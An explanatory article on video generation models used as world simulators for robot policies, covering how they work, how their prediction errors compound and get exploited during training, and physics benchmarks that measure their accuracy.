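# Video generation models as world simulators: safety risks and benchmarks

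## How video generators serve as simulators and why their errors matter for safety

A video generation model produces video from a text description, a still image or both. A video world simulator, or simulator, is a video generation model that people use for prediction. Given an image of a scene and the actions a robot or car is about to take there, it generates a video of what happens next. Engineers then use that video to test, steer or train the machine. They are usually interested in its policy, the program that chooses the machine's next action based on what the machine observes.

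The present debate began with *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on its video generator Sora. OpenAI argued that making such models larger was "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world", citing abilities that Sora had picked up without anyone programming them in. Scenes kept their three-dimensional layout as the camera moved, people often reappeared intact after passing behind something, and a bitten burger kept its bite marks. OpenAI also reported that Sora got shattering glass wrong, that food did not always change when someone ate it, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. OpenAI showed example videos but did not compare predictions with real events, so the report left open whether a model that makes convincing video also predicts correctly.

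### From noise to a predicted scene

One second of high-definition video at 24 frames contains roughly 150 million numbers, too many to generate directly without excessive computation. A network called an encoder compresses each clip into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder turns these lists back into video. The space of all possible short lists is called the latent space, and nearly all of the generation happens there. The encoder for OpenAI's Sora compresses video both within each frame and across time. Sora then processes the compressed video in small blocks, each covering one region of the picture for a brief moment, much as a language model processes text in word fragments.

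The generating itself works by removing noise. During training, a program takes the latent numbers of a real video and corrupts them over many small steps. Each step shrinks the numbers slightly and mixes in some random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ are the latent numbers before and after step $t$, $\epsilon_t$ is the fresh noise, and the small number $\beta_t$ sets how much of it the step adds. After enough steps nothing recognisable remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ then receives a partly corrupted version and the step number, and estimates the total noise $\epsilon$ in it. Training adjusts the network to make the average squared error as small as possible:

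$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a standard form. Sora's network estimates the clean video instead of the noise, which is roughly equivalent. To generate a new video, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise until a clean latent video remains for the decoder. Because the starting noise is random, two runs on the same input can produce different videos.

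The training formula contains no mass, no force and no rule that solid objects cannot pass through each other. Any physics the model learns comes from imitating videos of a world that obeys it. Training also averages the error over the whole picture, so small areas count for little. The gap between a gripper's fingertips and a cup's handle fills a tiny part of the picture, but it determines whether the gripper can lift the cup.

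To get a video of a particular scene rather than an arbitrary one, engineers give the network extra information, called the condition, during both training and generation. If the condition is a starting image, they commonly attach its latent numbers to the noisy ones so that the network can match the two position by position. If it is text, the network uses attention, a mechanism through which each word can influence each part of the video. A widely used technique called classifier-free guidance then strengthens the condition's effect. The network estimates the noise with and without the condition, and the program exaggerates the difference. The condition influences the video but doesn't guarantee that the video will match it, and Mei and colleagues count poor instruction-following among the field's main unsolved problems.

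A text condition such as "pick up the cup" doesn't specify how the robot should move, so a video of the cup going up can't show whether a particular movement of a particular arm would lift it. Testing that requires an action-conditioned model, whose input includes a specific sequence of actions, such as robot arm positions. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) by further training Veo 2, a general video generator, on a large collection of robot recordings. The new version takes a current image and a list of future arm poses and generates images meant to match those poses. Because a single camera misses a good deal, they tiled four views (from above, from the side and from each wrist) into one picture and had the model generate all four together.

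Researchers often use the wider term "world model" for any system that predicts how a scene will change. In *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition for robots that handle objects: the system must be able to predict what will happen if the robot pushes, grasps or opens something. They point out that a system that generates plausible futures does not meet this requirement if those futures do not follow from the robot's actions.

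Each pass of the model yields only a short clip, so the program extends it by feeding the latest predicted frames back in as the new starting point. A rollout is the sequence of events that a series of actions produces, either in the simulator or in reality. An open-loop rollout replays a fixed list of actions. In a closed-loop rollout, the policy reacts to each new predicted image as if it came from a camera. Choromanski and colleagues ran closed-loop episodes of eight seconds with a policy that plans at most one second of movement at a time, so each episode involves at least eight exchanges between policy and simulator. After the first exchange, the policy reacts to images of a situation that never existed, and any mistake in those images becomes part of the next starting point.

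By late 2026 several companies offer systems of this kind. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) presented a commercial video generator adapted to run frame by frame for up to two minutes, responding to camera movements or robot commands. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of openly released models from the chip maker NVIDIA that use one architecture to take in and generate language, images, video, sound and actions. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced additions to the family in November. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates up to a minute of video and can also output explicit 3D reconstructions of real places. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, announced in October 2026, generates a world that a user can move through and change while it is running. Google DeepMind puts its limit at about a minute of continuous interaction and warns that objects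 may drift or fail to persist. In the company's robotics demonstration, a language model sends Genie 4 the steps of a plan as text captions, which give much looser control than a list of arm poses.

### How a physics engine differs

The older way to simulate a robot is with a physics engine, a program that computes motion from hand-written equations and object models. To simulate a robot arm lifting a mug, an engineer enters the mug's shape, weight and friction, along with details of the arm's joints and the table. The engine calculates the forces and contacts, advances the scene by a tiny time step, and repeats. The program stores the mug as a separate object, so the mug doesn't disappear when the arm hides it, and the engineer can read its position as a number.

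Most of the work is in preparation. Someone has to build or find a digital version of every object, and Choromanski and colleagues report that matching the simulated picture to real camera images can take experts months. Even then, the engine relies on simplified shapes and materials, so a policy that works in the engine may fail on the robot. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

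Cloth is hard to simulate in a physics engine. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a mug, but a towel can take on an enormous range of shapes, touches itself as it folds, and behaves differently depending on weave and dampness that nobody has measured. Liquids are also hard to simulate because they split, merge and splash. People are harder still, because they react to the robot for reasons that no equation of motion covers. A video model avoids this modelling work because its training videos are full of towels, soup and people, and a photograph is enough to set up a scene. Mei and colleagues treat the simulation of soft objects as one of the main attractions of video models for robotics.

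Even with many examples of something, a video model can get it wrong. The same survey cites generated videos in which a drink pours into a cup but the amount of liquid in the cup does not change. Some properties, such as weight, are also invisible to a camera. A photograph does not show whether a milk carton is full or nearly empty. An engineer using a physics engine has to enter a weight, which may be wrong, but a colleague can see the number and question it. A video model shows the carton rising easily or tipping over but gives no weight to check.

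Physics engines still have the advantage in small, contact-heavy work. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator remains weak at contact with small objects and that the built-in structure of physics engines helps there. Conventional simulation is also expanding further into this kind of work. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) presents NVIDIA's Isaac Lab 3.0 among tools for teaching robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. GRAIL, a project Docca describes, combines the two approaches by using world models to generate 3D objects and scenes for a conventional simulator.

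Mei and colleagues still call physics-based simulation the best available alternative to testing on hardware. They also credit video models with higher fidelity, which is in tension with the physics violations they list. The fidelity claim seems most defensible for appearance and variety of scenes, and much less so for forces and contacts.

### Testing, choosing and training

The most straightforward use is testing a policy. Choromanski and colleagues tested whether a robot would notice hazards that its instructions did not mention. They edited photographs of the robot's workspace to add dangerous items, then let the policy act in the simulator. When told to close a laptop with a pair of scissors in the way, the simulated robot shut the lid without moving the scissors, which could break the screen. The real robot did the same when the team recreated the scene with props. Simulation lets researchers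 search for such behaviour without putting people at risk. Runway also advertises policy testing as a use of its robotics model, and describes it as faster and significantly safer than testing in the real world.

A simulator can also help a robot choose actions while it works. For example, a robot that has to push a mug to the far side of a table can propose several pushes, generate a video of each, score the final frames by how closely they match a picture of the goal, and keep the best. In a common variant, the cross-entropy method, it then samples new pushes close to the best ones and repeats the process. The robot carries out the first part of the best plan, takes a new camera image and plans again. Speed is a practical obstacle because a planner needs many candidate videos for every decision, and Mei and colleagues report about 12 frames per second for Veo 3 on one data-centre graphics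 processor.

Engineers can use the simulator to generate experience for training a robot's policy. They can generate videos of a robot folding towels in hundreds of different kitchens, estimate the arm movements that would produce each video, and train a policy to copy them. They can also let the policy practise inside the simulator by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward may come from a vision-language model (one that processes images and text) that scores the generated video in place of a person. This model can also make mistakes, so the policy may learn from an incorrect score on an inaccurate video.

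These uses require different levels of accuracy. A simulator used to compare two policies can misjudge how well each performs, as long as it ranks them correctly. Planning and training require more accuracy because they search for actions that score well, including bad actions that the simulator wrongly scores highly. Scoring well through the simulator's errors instead of by doing the task is called model exploitation. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for improving them.

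### Errors and the harm they do

Most work on the safety of video generation has dealt with a different danger, harmful content. *T2VSafetyBench* tests nine generators on 14 aspects of illegal or unethical content. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 392 starting images with text prompts in ten categories, such as violence and self-harm, and uses an AI judge to rate how unsafe the resulting videos are. A simulator could score perfectly on both benchmarks and still make a dangerous physical error, such as showing a pan of hot oil on the stove after a robot's elbow has knocked it off.

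A video generator can harm film viewers through what it shows, but it harms people who use it as a simulator when it wrongly omits or adds something. These concerns can conflict. A content filter should block a video of a robot arm crushing someone's hand, but a safety tester needs that video if the robot's policy would really do that. Choromanski and colleagues mention that Veo's developers filtered unsafe material out of its training videos. This is sensible for a public video generator, but it may leave a simulator with fewer examples of things going badly.

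Simulators make several kinds of error. Objects may appear or vanish, as when a glass disappears after an arm passes in front of it. Choromanski and colleagues show a case in which a new object appears on the table while the gripper is handling another one. Motion may be wrong, as when a dropped plate drifts slowly down. The simulator may also fail to follow the actions. For example, the commands may move the arm ten centimetres to the left of a cup, while the video shows it reaching straight for the handle. Mei and colleagues describe a similar error in ordinary video generation, where models pan the camera even when asked to keep it fixed, because the camera often pans in their training videos.

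The last kind of error is a wrong outcome, which is the hardest to catch. In the video, the arm follows its commands, everything moves naturally, and the mug ends up on the shelf, but in reality the same movements would have let the mug slip. The video is perfectly plausible, meaning it looks as if it could happen, so only a comparison with the real event would reveal the error. When the false outcome is a success, the error is called a hallucinated success.

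A simulator can also wrongly predict failure, which wastes effort and may lead engineers to discard a good policy. Optimism bias, the tendency to predict success for actions that fail, is more worrying for safety. Mei and colleagues link it to training data with too few failures and mention hallucinated grasps as one symptom.

The harm an error causes depends on how the simulator is used. In testing, an error can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a care home tests a serving robot in a simulator, and the residents stay in their chairs in every rollout. Real residents sometimes stand up without warning, so the robot enters service with a clean record but has never been tested on how it responds when they do. The simulator's output is also unlikely to reveal such gaps. Mei and colleagues note that existing video models cannot estimate the uncertainty of their outputs, apart from a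 few research systems whose estimates are reliable only in situations like those in the training data.

A robot that plans with a simulator can do damage sooner, because no engineer reviews the prediction before the robot moves. If the simulator leaves out a wine glass hidden behind a cereal box, a path through the glass looks as good as any other, and the robot may take it. A new camera image after each move limits how long the robot follows a bad plan, but it can come too late to save the glass.

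A robot trained in a simulator can learn behaviour that relies on the simulator's errors. If wet floors grip like dry ones in the simulator, a delivery robot trained there will learn to brake too late on wet floors, and every robot that runs a copy of its policy will brake too late as well. Testing the policy in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because braking late works there.

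## Theory: how prediction errors grow and how agents come to exploit them

The wet floor and the hidden wine glass are invented examples, but there are theoretical reasons to expect similar failures. The theory comes mostly from reinforcement learning and predates video simulators. Researchers developed it for simpler models, which might describe a situation with a dozen joint angles and speeds, so how well each argument applies to video depends on its assumptions.

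### Small errors add up

The starting point is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. It limits how far a policy's results in a simulator can differ from its results in reality. The lemma treats the world as a series of states, a state being the full situation at one moment. At each step the policy takes an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its value is the total reward it can expect, with each step counting slightly less than the one before, by a factor $\gamma$ just below 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma as

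$$\left|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in reality and $\hat V^{\pi}$ is its value in the simulator. The simulator's largest reward error is $\epsilon_R$, and its largest error in predicting the next state is $\epsilon_T$. Each prediction error is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and true probabilities of every possible next state, so the simulator puts at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong states. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that still matter, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

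The bound grows linearly with the horizon for reward errors but quadratically for prediction errors, because a wrong reward counts only once, while a wrong state can affect every later step. A longer rollout has more steps where a prediction can go wrong and more later steps for each error to affect, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound.

The lemma covers the worst case. It uses the largest prediction error over all states and actions, and assumes that every error does as much damage to the score as possible. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this maximum is hard to measure, while training reduces the average error on recorded data. The usual proof is also loose because it counts more misplaced probability at every step, and over a long rollout the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which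 is the share of probability on which the simulator and reality still agree. Each step preserves at least $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ is left after $t$ steps.

Suppose that a rollout stays correct with probability 0.98 each second, which corresponds to $\epsilon_T = 0.04$ with one-second steps. The 0.98 is an assumption, not a measurement of either system discussed here. The probability that the rollout is still correct is $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$ after 8 seconds, the length of the episodes that Choromanski and colleagues ran, and 0.09 after 120 seconds, the limit Runway gives for GWM-1. If the policy can earn one point per second, the older bound, without discounting, allows the simulated score to be off by 0.56 points out of 8, and Lobel and Parr's bound allows 0.54. Over 120 seconds, the older bound gives 143 points, more than the 120 points the policy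 could earn, and Lobel and Parr's gives 74.

Lobel and Parr also prove that their bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions, by constructing two tiny worlds, one real and one simulated, that reach it. In the real world, a rewarding state lasts forever. In the simulated one, each step from that state has probability $\epsilon_T/2$ of leading to a state with no reward and no exit.

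Errors in video rollouts can do less harm than that. A mug drawn one centimetre too far left may make no difference, because a policy that reacts to the images can reach for the mug where it now appears. But the 0.98 may also fall as the rollout goes on. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes compounding errors in video simulators partly to the model's reuse of its own frames and partly to the policy, which drifts during training away from the behaviour in the simulator's data.

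Analyses of video generators derive different growth rates for prediction errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models*, derive an upper bound on a clip's error that rises linearly with the number of generation steps preceding the clip. *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (2025) finds that error grows linearly in expectation and quadratically in the worst case. In *Cycle-World* (2026), each step multiplies the error from the previous step by a constant. If that constant is 1.1, an initial error grows almost sevenfold in 20 steps, and if it is 0.9, the error shrinks to about an eighth. A bound in *TriTD* (2026) gives early errors more weight because they have longer to spread. If 90% of the error carries over at each step, an error in the first of ten chunks of video counts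 6.5 times as much as the same error in the last.

These results are compatible because they measure error in different ways and make different assumptions about how each step changes the error from earlier steps. All of them are upper bounds. Wang, Zhang and their co-authors leave a lower bound on accumulation to future work, so they have not proved that errors must build up, although later clips were further from real video in all four systems they measured.

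A proof for a simplified case shows that a generator must forget. A generator that works in steps receives only a limited number of past frames. If the camera tilts up to the sky for long enough, those frames no longer contain the street, and the model has to make up a new one when the camera comes back down. More training data of the same kind does not help. In a maze game, a model given the last 16 frames reproduced features such as wall colour correctly in 52% of cases when they lay within those frames, and in 3% when they lay 16 to 48 frames back. Giving the model 112 frames raised the second figure to 28%. However, picture quality decayed faster in models that remembered more, probably because old frames also pass on their noise. In a driving simulator, the model could forget a child who walks behind a parked van before the child reaches the other side.

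The usual response to these problems is to take fewer prediction steps. Luo and colleagues cite work that keeps rollouts in a learned model below ten steps for this reason. Another option is to predict many moments at once, as video generators do when they produce a chunk of frames, though each prediction is then harder. Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts close to the critical moment, so the simulator doesn't have to predict the long approach to it.

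### Searching for high scores finds the errors

The discussion so far has covered how wrong a fixed policy's score can be. Using the scores to choose or train a policy makes the problem worse, because it favours whatever the simulator overrates.

If a simulator turns 40% of failures into successes, a policy that really succeeds half the time scores $50 + 0.4 \times 50 = 70\%$, and one that really succeeds 80% of the time scores 88%. Both scores are too high, but the better policy still scores higher. The gap has narrowed from 30 points to 18, so an engineer needs about twice as many rollouts to tell the two apart.

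Now suppose the simulator shows 90% of failures as successes for one odd grasp, such as pinching a mug's rim with a single fingertip. A policy that always uses this grasp and really succeeds 20% of the time scores $20 + 0.9 \times 80 = 92\%$ in the simulator, beating the policy that really succeeds 80% of the time.

In the first case, the simulator kept the policies in the right order because it overstated every policy's performance at the same rate. The order can reverse if that rate depends on what the policy does. An engineer comparing two ordinary policies may never encounter the fingertip grasp, but a training algorithm tries thousands of variations and reinforces the ones that score well. For this reason, the manipulation survey by Wang and colleagues warns about improving policies in a simulator.

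Planning has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a simulator wrongly shows 1% of failing pushes as successes, a single prediction will rarely mislead the robot. But if the robot considers 200 pushes that would all fail, and the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will look like a success and the robot will choose it.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average accuracy is therefore the wrong goal for a simulator. One that is 99% accurate can be wrong about a single crucial event, and a policy can learn to bring about that event again and again. They propose training the simulator against an adversary:

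$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\left|V_{\pi}(M)-V_{\pi}(\hat M)\right|$$

The adversary searches for the policy $\pi$ whose value differs most between the real world $M$ and the simulator $\hat M$, and training the simulator then reduces that difference. The simulator can therefore leave out the static on a background television without penalty, because the static doesn't affect reward, although a measure of picture accuracy would penalise the omission.

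They also prove that finding the worst policy is a standard reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step, as estimated by a trained critic. The methods used to train robots can therefore also be used to search for a simulator's faults. In their continuous control experiments, this approach cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Those tasks were far simpler than predicting video, and the method needs real-world data for the policies it tests, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect.

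Lobel and Parr show that the loss from exploitation is limited. If a policy is the best possible one in the simulator, its performance in reality falls short of the best achievable by at most twice their bound on the scoring error. A simulator that is accurate everywhere is therefore safe to optimise against. Exploitation is a concern only if the simulator is badly wrong somewhere and the search can get there.

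An agent can exploit a simulator's errors even when the simulator has low error on recorded data. A version of the simulation lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the simulator. Training changes which states and actions the policy visits. Luo and colleagues give a version with two terms, one for the simulator's error on its training data and one for how far the policy departs from the policy that collected the data. Both terms grow with the square of the horizon. During training, the simulator's predictions for a policy can therefore become less accurate while the policy's score rises.

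### What the recordings leave undetermined

The third argument is that training data mostly shows one kind of action for each situation, because people who record robot demonstrations usually act sensibly. Drivers, similarly, brake when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, so a simulator trained on their videos has many examples of pedestrians reaching the other side and few of what happens when the car keeps going.

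Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, make this precise for a model that predicts only whether an attempt succeeds. Their data consist of $n$ examples $(x_i, a_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ the action and $y_i$ the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A predictor $f(x,a)$ scores how likely success is, and $\hat R_D(f)$ is its average error on the data $D$. Their Proposition 1 supposes that the situation fixes the action, so that $a_i = \pi(x_i)$ in every example. Then for any predictor $f$ there is another predictor that ignores the action and fits the data equally well:

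$$h_f(x) = f(x,\pi(x)), \qquad \hat R_D(h_f) = \hat R_D(f)$$

This follows because the action in every recorded example is $\pi(x_i)$, so the two predictors give the same answer and make the same error. They can differ only on actions for which the data contain no outcomes. If nearly all the recordings end in success, a predictor that ignores the action will predict success for both a careful reach and a clumsy one, which is one possible source of optimism bias.

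Xu and colleagues stress that the proposition allows a model to ignore actions but does not show that trained networks do so. A network may learn from related situations in which people acted differently, and real demonstrations vary. The proposition also concerns a simple success score, while a video model has to predict every frame. Its training therefore rewards learning how commands move the arm, even if it learns little about whether a different grip would have dropped the mug.

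The argument suggests that training data should include failures that start from the same situations as successes. If the failures come from different scenes, the model can predict failure from the scene alone. Xu and colleagues' second proposition covers a dataset of $n$ examples with $m$ matched pairs, in which one action succeeds and another fails from the same situation. A predictor that ignores actions must give both members of a pair the same score, so its average error on the dataset cannot fall below $\frac{2m}{n}\log 2$. A predictor that uses the action can bring its error on the pairs close to zero. Their repair method, CureWM, builds on this idea by altering successful demonstrations and running the altered versions to see which fail.

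### Penalising uncertainty

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from a fixed set of recordings, have dealt with these problems for years. One standard remedy is to lower the reward wherever the model seems unreliable. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error there, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, a penalty of 30 points for the strange fingertip grasp and 5 for the familiar one would change the scores from 92 and 88 to 62 and 83, and the better policy would win.

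If $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised score never exceeds its value in reality. Under the same conditions, the policy with the best penalised score falls short of any other policy in reality by at most twice that other policy's penalty.

In practice nobody has such a $u$, so Yu and colleagues train several copies of the model, have each one predict its own margin of error, and use the largest as an estimate. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they leave $\lambda$ for the user to set. They tested the method on simulated walking robots, using a scale where 100 is expert performance. On one dataset it scored 63, while a similar method without the penalty scored 10. On another it scored 24 and the other method scored 56, so the penalty can also lower performance.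 *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the same penalty to training policies for real robots.

The other standard remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded data. Some methods restrict it to actions like those in the recordings, while MOReL ends a rollout once the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues object that recorded behaviour is often mediocre and that a new task may require actions nobody recorded. Staying close to the data also limits safety testing, because the dangerous situations a tester most wants to explore are often missing from the recordings.

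There is also some doubt about why the penalties work. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model in several of these methods with a perfect one. The methods then failed completely in most environments, even though performance should have improved with no model error left to exploit.

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts that researchers use to limit compounding error. Some states appear only at the end of a rollout, so the algorithm relies on guesses about their future value that it never corrects, and those guesses keep rising. Model exploitation could explain such large values only if the rewards had reached about 100 million, but they stayed below 10. Some failures in learned simulators therefore have causes other than exploitation. Replacing the learned model with a perfect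 one can separate the two causes, but no perfect model exists for a robot in a real kitchen.

The main weakness of the penalty is that the uncertainty estimate can be wrong. If it gave the fingertip grasp the same 5-point penalty as the familiar one, the fingertip grasp would score 87 and the familiar one 83, so the wrong policy would win again. Optimisation makes this more likely, because the highest penalised scores now belong to actions that the simulator overrates and whose uncertainty it underestimates.

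A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several copies from different random starting points, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions disagree. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports that this can fail in one family of robot world models, because something new in the world need not look new in the model's input. For example, if a full milk carton looked just like the empty ones in the training data, all the copies would agree on a wrong prediction. The paper also cites a finding that, in another family of models, long rollouts drift towards familiar-looking states. Disagreement shrinks there while the true error grows, and the model overestimates rewards if those states happen to be rewarding.

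Uncertainty estimates for video models are newer and still weak. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) presents a model that marks low-confidence regions in the video it generates, and in some examples these regions coincide with hallucinated objects. Across robot manipulation videos, the correlation between the model's confidence and its actual error was −0.373 for one version and −0.172 for another. Higher confidence therefore tended to go with lower error, but if these are ordinary linear correlations, confidence accounts for only about 14% and 3% of the variation in error. A penalty based on such estimates would miss many of the errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

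## Tests against known physics

The theory predicts that a simulator will be least reliable in situations missing from its training data, but it does not predict how large a video model's errors will be. Researchers can measure those errors most precisely when they know the correct outcome, either because a program computed the scene from equations or because someone filmed the experiment.

### A computed world of balls and blocks

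Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, built a two-dimensional world of coloured shapes in which the opening frames determine everything that follows. In the simplest scenario, a ball moves sideways at constant speed. In the others, two balls collide without losing energy, or a ball launched sideways falls in a curve. The team trained video generators with a design like Sora's on up to three million clips of these scenarios. They trained everything except the encoder from scratch, so they knew exactly what each generator had learned from, which outsiders rarely know about a commercial model.

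In each test, the generator received three frames, enough to work out the ball's speed, and produced the rest of a 32-frame clip. The team measured the speeds in the generated clip and averaged their difference from the true ones:

$$e=\frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of usable frames, $v_t^i$ is the speed of ball $i$ in frame $t$ of the generated clip, and $\hat v_t^i$ is its true speed. The same measurement on the true clips gives an error of 0.010, because reading positions from pixels is slightly inexact.

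A large generator trained on three million clips had an error of 0.012 for constant motion, close to the minimum, when the ball's size and speed were within the range of the training data. When they were outside that range (out of distribution), the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. This is a substantial error, since speeds in the team's other single-ball tests ranged from 1 to 4 and the task only requires the ball to keep moving as before.

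More data and larger networks helped only in familiar conditions. In those conditions, the smallest network, trained on 30,000 clips, had an error of 0.022, nearly twice that of the large one. Outside the training distribution, a medium-sized network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to three million clips, and a still larger network did no better.

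The team also tested new combinations of familiar objects. In each scene, a red ball and four other objects fell and knocked into each other. The team chose the four from eight types, such as jars, bars and sticks, and kept ten of the 70 possible combinations out of training. The scenes were too cluttered to measure speeds, so people judged whether each video broke the laws of physics. After a model trained on six combinations, 67% of its videos of new combinations broke those laws. The figure fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and 10% with 60.

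Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add more varied combinations, not just more video. This experiment cannot fully separate the two effects, because each added combination also added 100,000 clips. Their tests with single balls support the conclusion better. When the team kept the number of clips at 200,000 but filled in part of a missing range of speeds, the generator became more accurate on the speeds that were still missing.

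### Copying the nearest case

Those tests also suggest how the errors arise. In one, the training clips showed balls moving only at speeds of 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4. When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed between these ranges, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up towards one of them. With a narrower gap, the generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Similarly, errors in collisions stayed small for combinations of speeds that had training examples on all sides, but became large outside the range of the training data.

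In another test, Kang and colleagues trained a generator on clips of fast balls and mirrored some of the clips, so that balls moved in both directions. When the opening frames showed a slow ball moving right, the ball sometimes turned round and went left. Without the mirrored clips, the generated balls always kept their direction. The researchers interpret the reversals as the generator copying the training clip that most resembles the new situation, even if that clip shows motion in the opposite direction.

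The team tested which features determine the resemblance by training generators on pairs of features that always occurred together, then giving them opening frames that combined the features differently. Generators trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square right after the opening frames, and a red square into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour had more influence than shape. Comparing the other pairs showed that colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape.

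This order is unfortunate for robotics, where an object's shape matters far more for gripping than its colour. The order may not hold generally, because the comparisons used constant motion and only a few widely separated values, such as sizes of 0.7 and 1.4. A smaller difference in size might have counted for less.

The generators could also combine events from separate training clips. In one training set, each clip showed either a blue square moving while a red ball stood still, or the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. When both moved at once in a test, the generator predicted both movements correctly. A simulator that recombines familiar events could be useful in an ordinary kitchen without having learned any general law. It would be weakest at predicting accidents, which often involve unusual speeds or forces.

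Some errors came from a lack of detail in the picture rather than from copying. When a ball was only a pixel or so wider or narrower than a gap, the picture did not show clearly whether the ball would fit, and the generator sometimes produced a convincing video of the wrong outcome. Knowing the laws of motion would not help in these cases.

### Comparing predictions with filmed experiments

Real scenes include liquids, shadows and friction, which tests with coloured balls leave out. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 filmed experiments. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of toppling dominoes stops the chain. In others, a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. The team performed each experiment twice under identical conditions and filmed it from three angles, producing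 396 eight-second videos. A video generator receives the first three seconds, or only the final frame of that clip if it accepts only a still image, and has to produce the remaining five seconds. Most generators also receive a text description of the scene.

A program then marks where something moves in the real video and in the generated one, and measures how well the marked areas overlap:

$$\text{Spatial IoU}=\frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

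The numerator is the area with movement in both the real video ($M_{\text{real}}$) and the generated one ($M_{\text{gen}}$), and the denominator is the area with movement in at least one. If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 100 pixels and share 50 of them, the score is 50/150, or one third. Two similar measures account for when the movement happens and how much there is, and a fourth compares the videos pixel by pixel. The final score is scaled so that a second real video of the same experiment would get 100%.

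In January 2025 the best model scored 29.5%. Motamed and colleagues also found no relationship between a model's physical accuracy and how realistic its videos looked. They tested only eight versions of six models, so they could have missed a weak relationship, but the result suggests that a simulator shouldn't be trusted just because its videos look realistic.

Scores have since risen. *Cosmos 3* reports that NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super scores 43.8% when it starts from a single image and 59.7% when it starts from a three-second clip. Unlike a still image, the clip shows how fast things are moving, so a simulator that receives several recent camera frames has an advantage.

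*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) checked the Physics-IQ benchmark and found that part of the score has nothing to do with physics. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear or incorrect descriptions, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. The team corrected these problems, changed how the scores are combined, and tested six models that generate video from a single image. xAI's Grok Imagine Video scored 34.8, HunyuanVideo-1.5 33.4, Wan 2.2 32.2, Cosmos3-Nano 29.1, Sora 2 26.5 and P-Video 25.3. Four of the 15 pairs of models swapped order compared with the original benchmark, so small differences in the original scores are weak evidence of which model is better at physics.

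Sora 2's results show how unstable such a score can be. With the original descriptions and scoring, the model scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, 13.5 in December and an average of 12.7 in April 2026. Better descriptions raised the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. Camera movement changes the whole picture, so it lowers the score even if every object behaves correctly. Whatever caused the decline, a company that rents a simulator online can't assume that last year's test results still apply to the model now offered under the same name.

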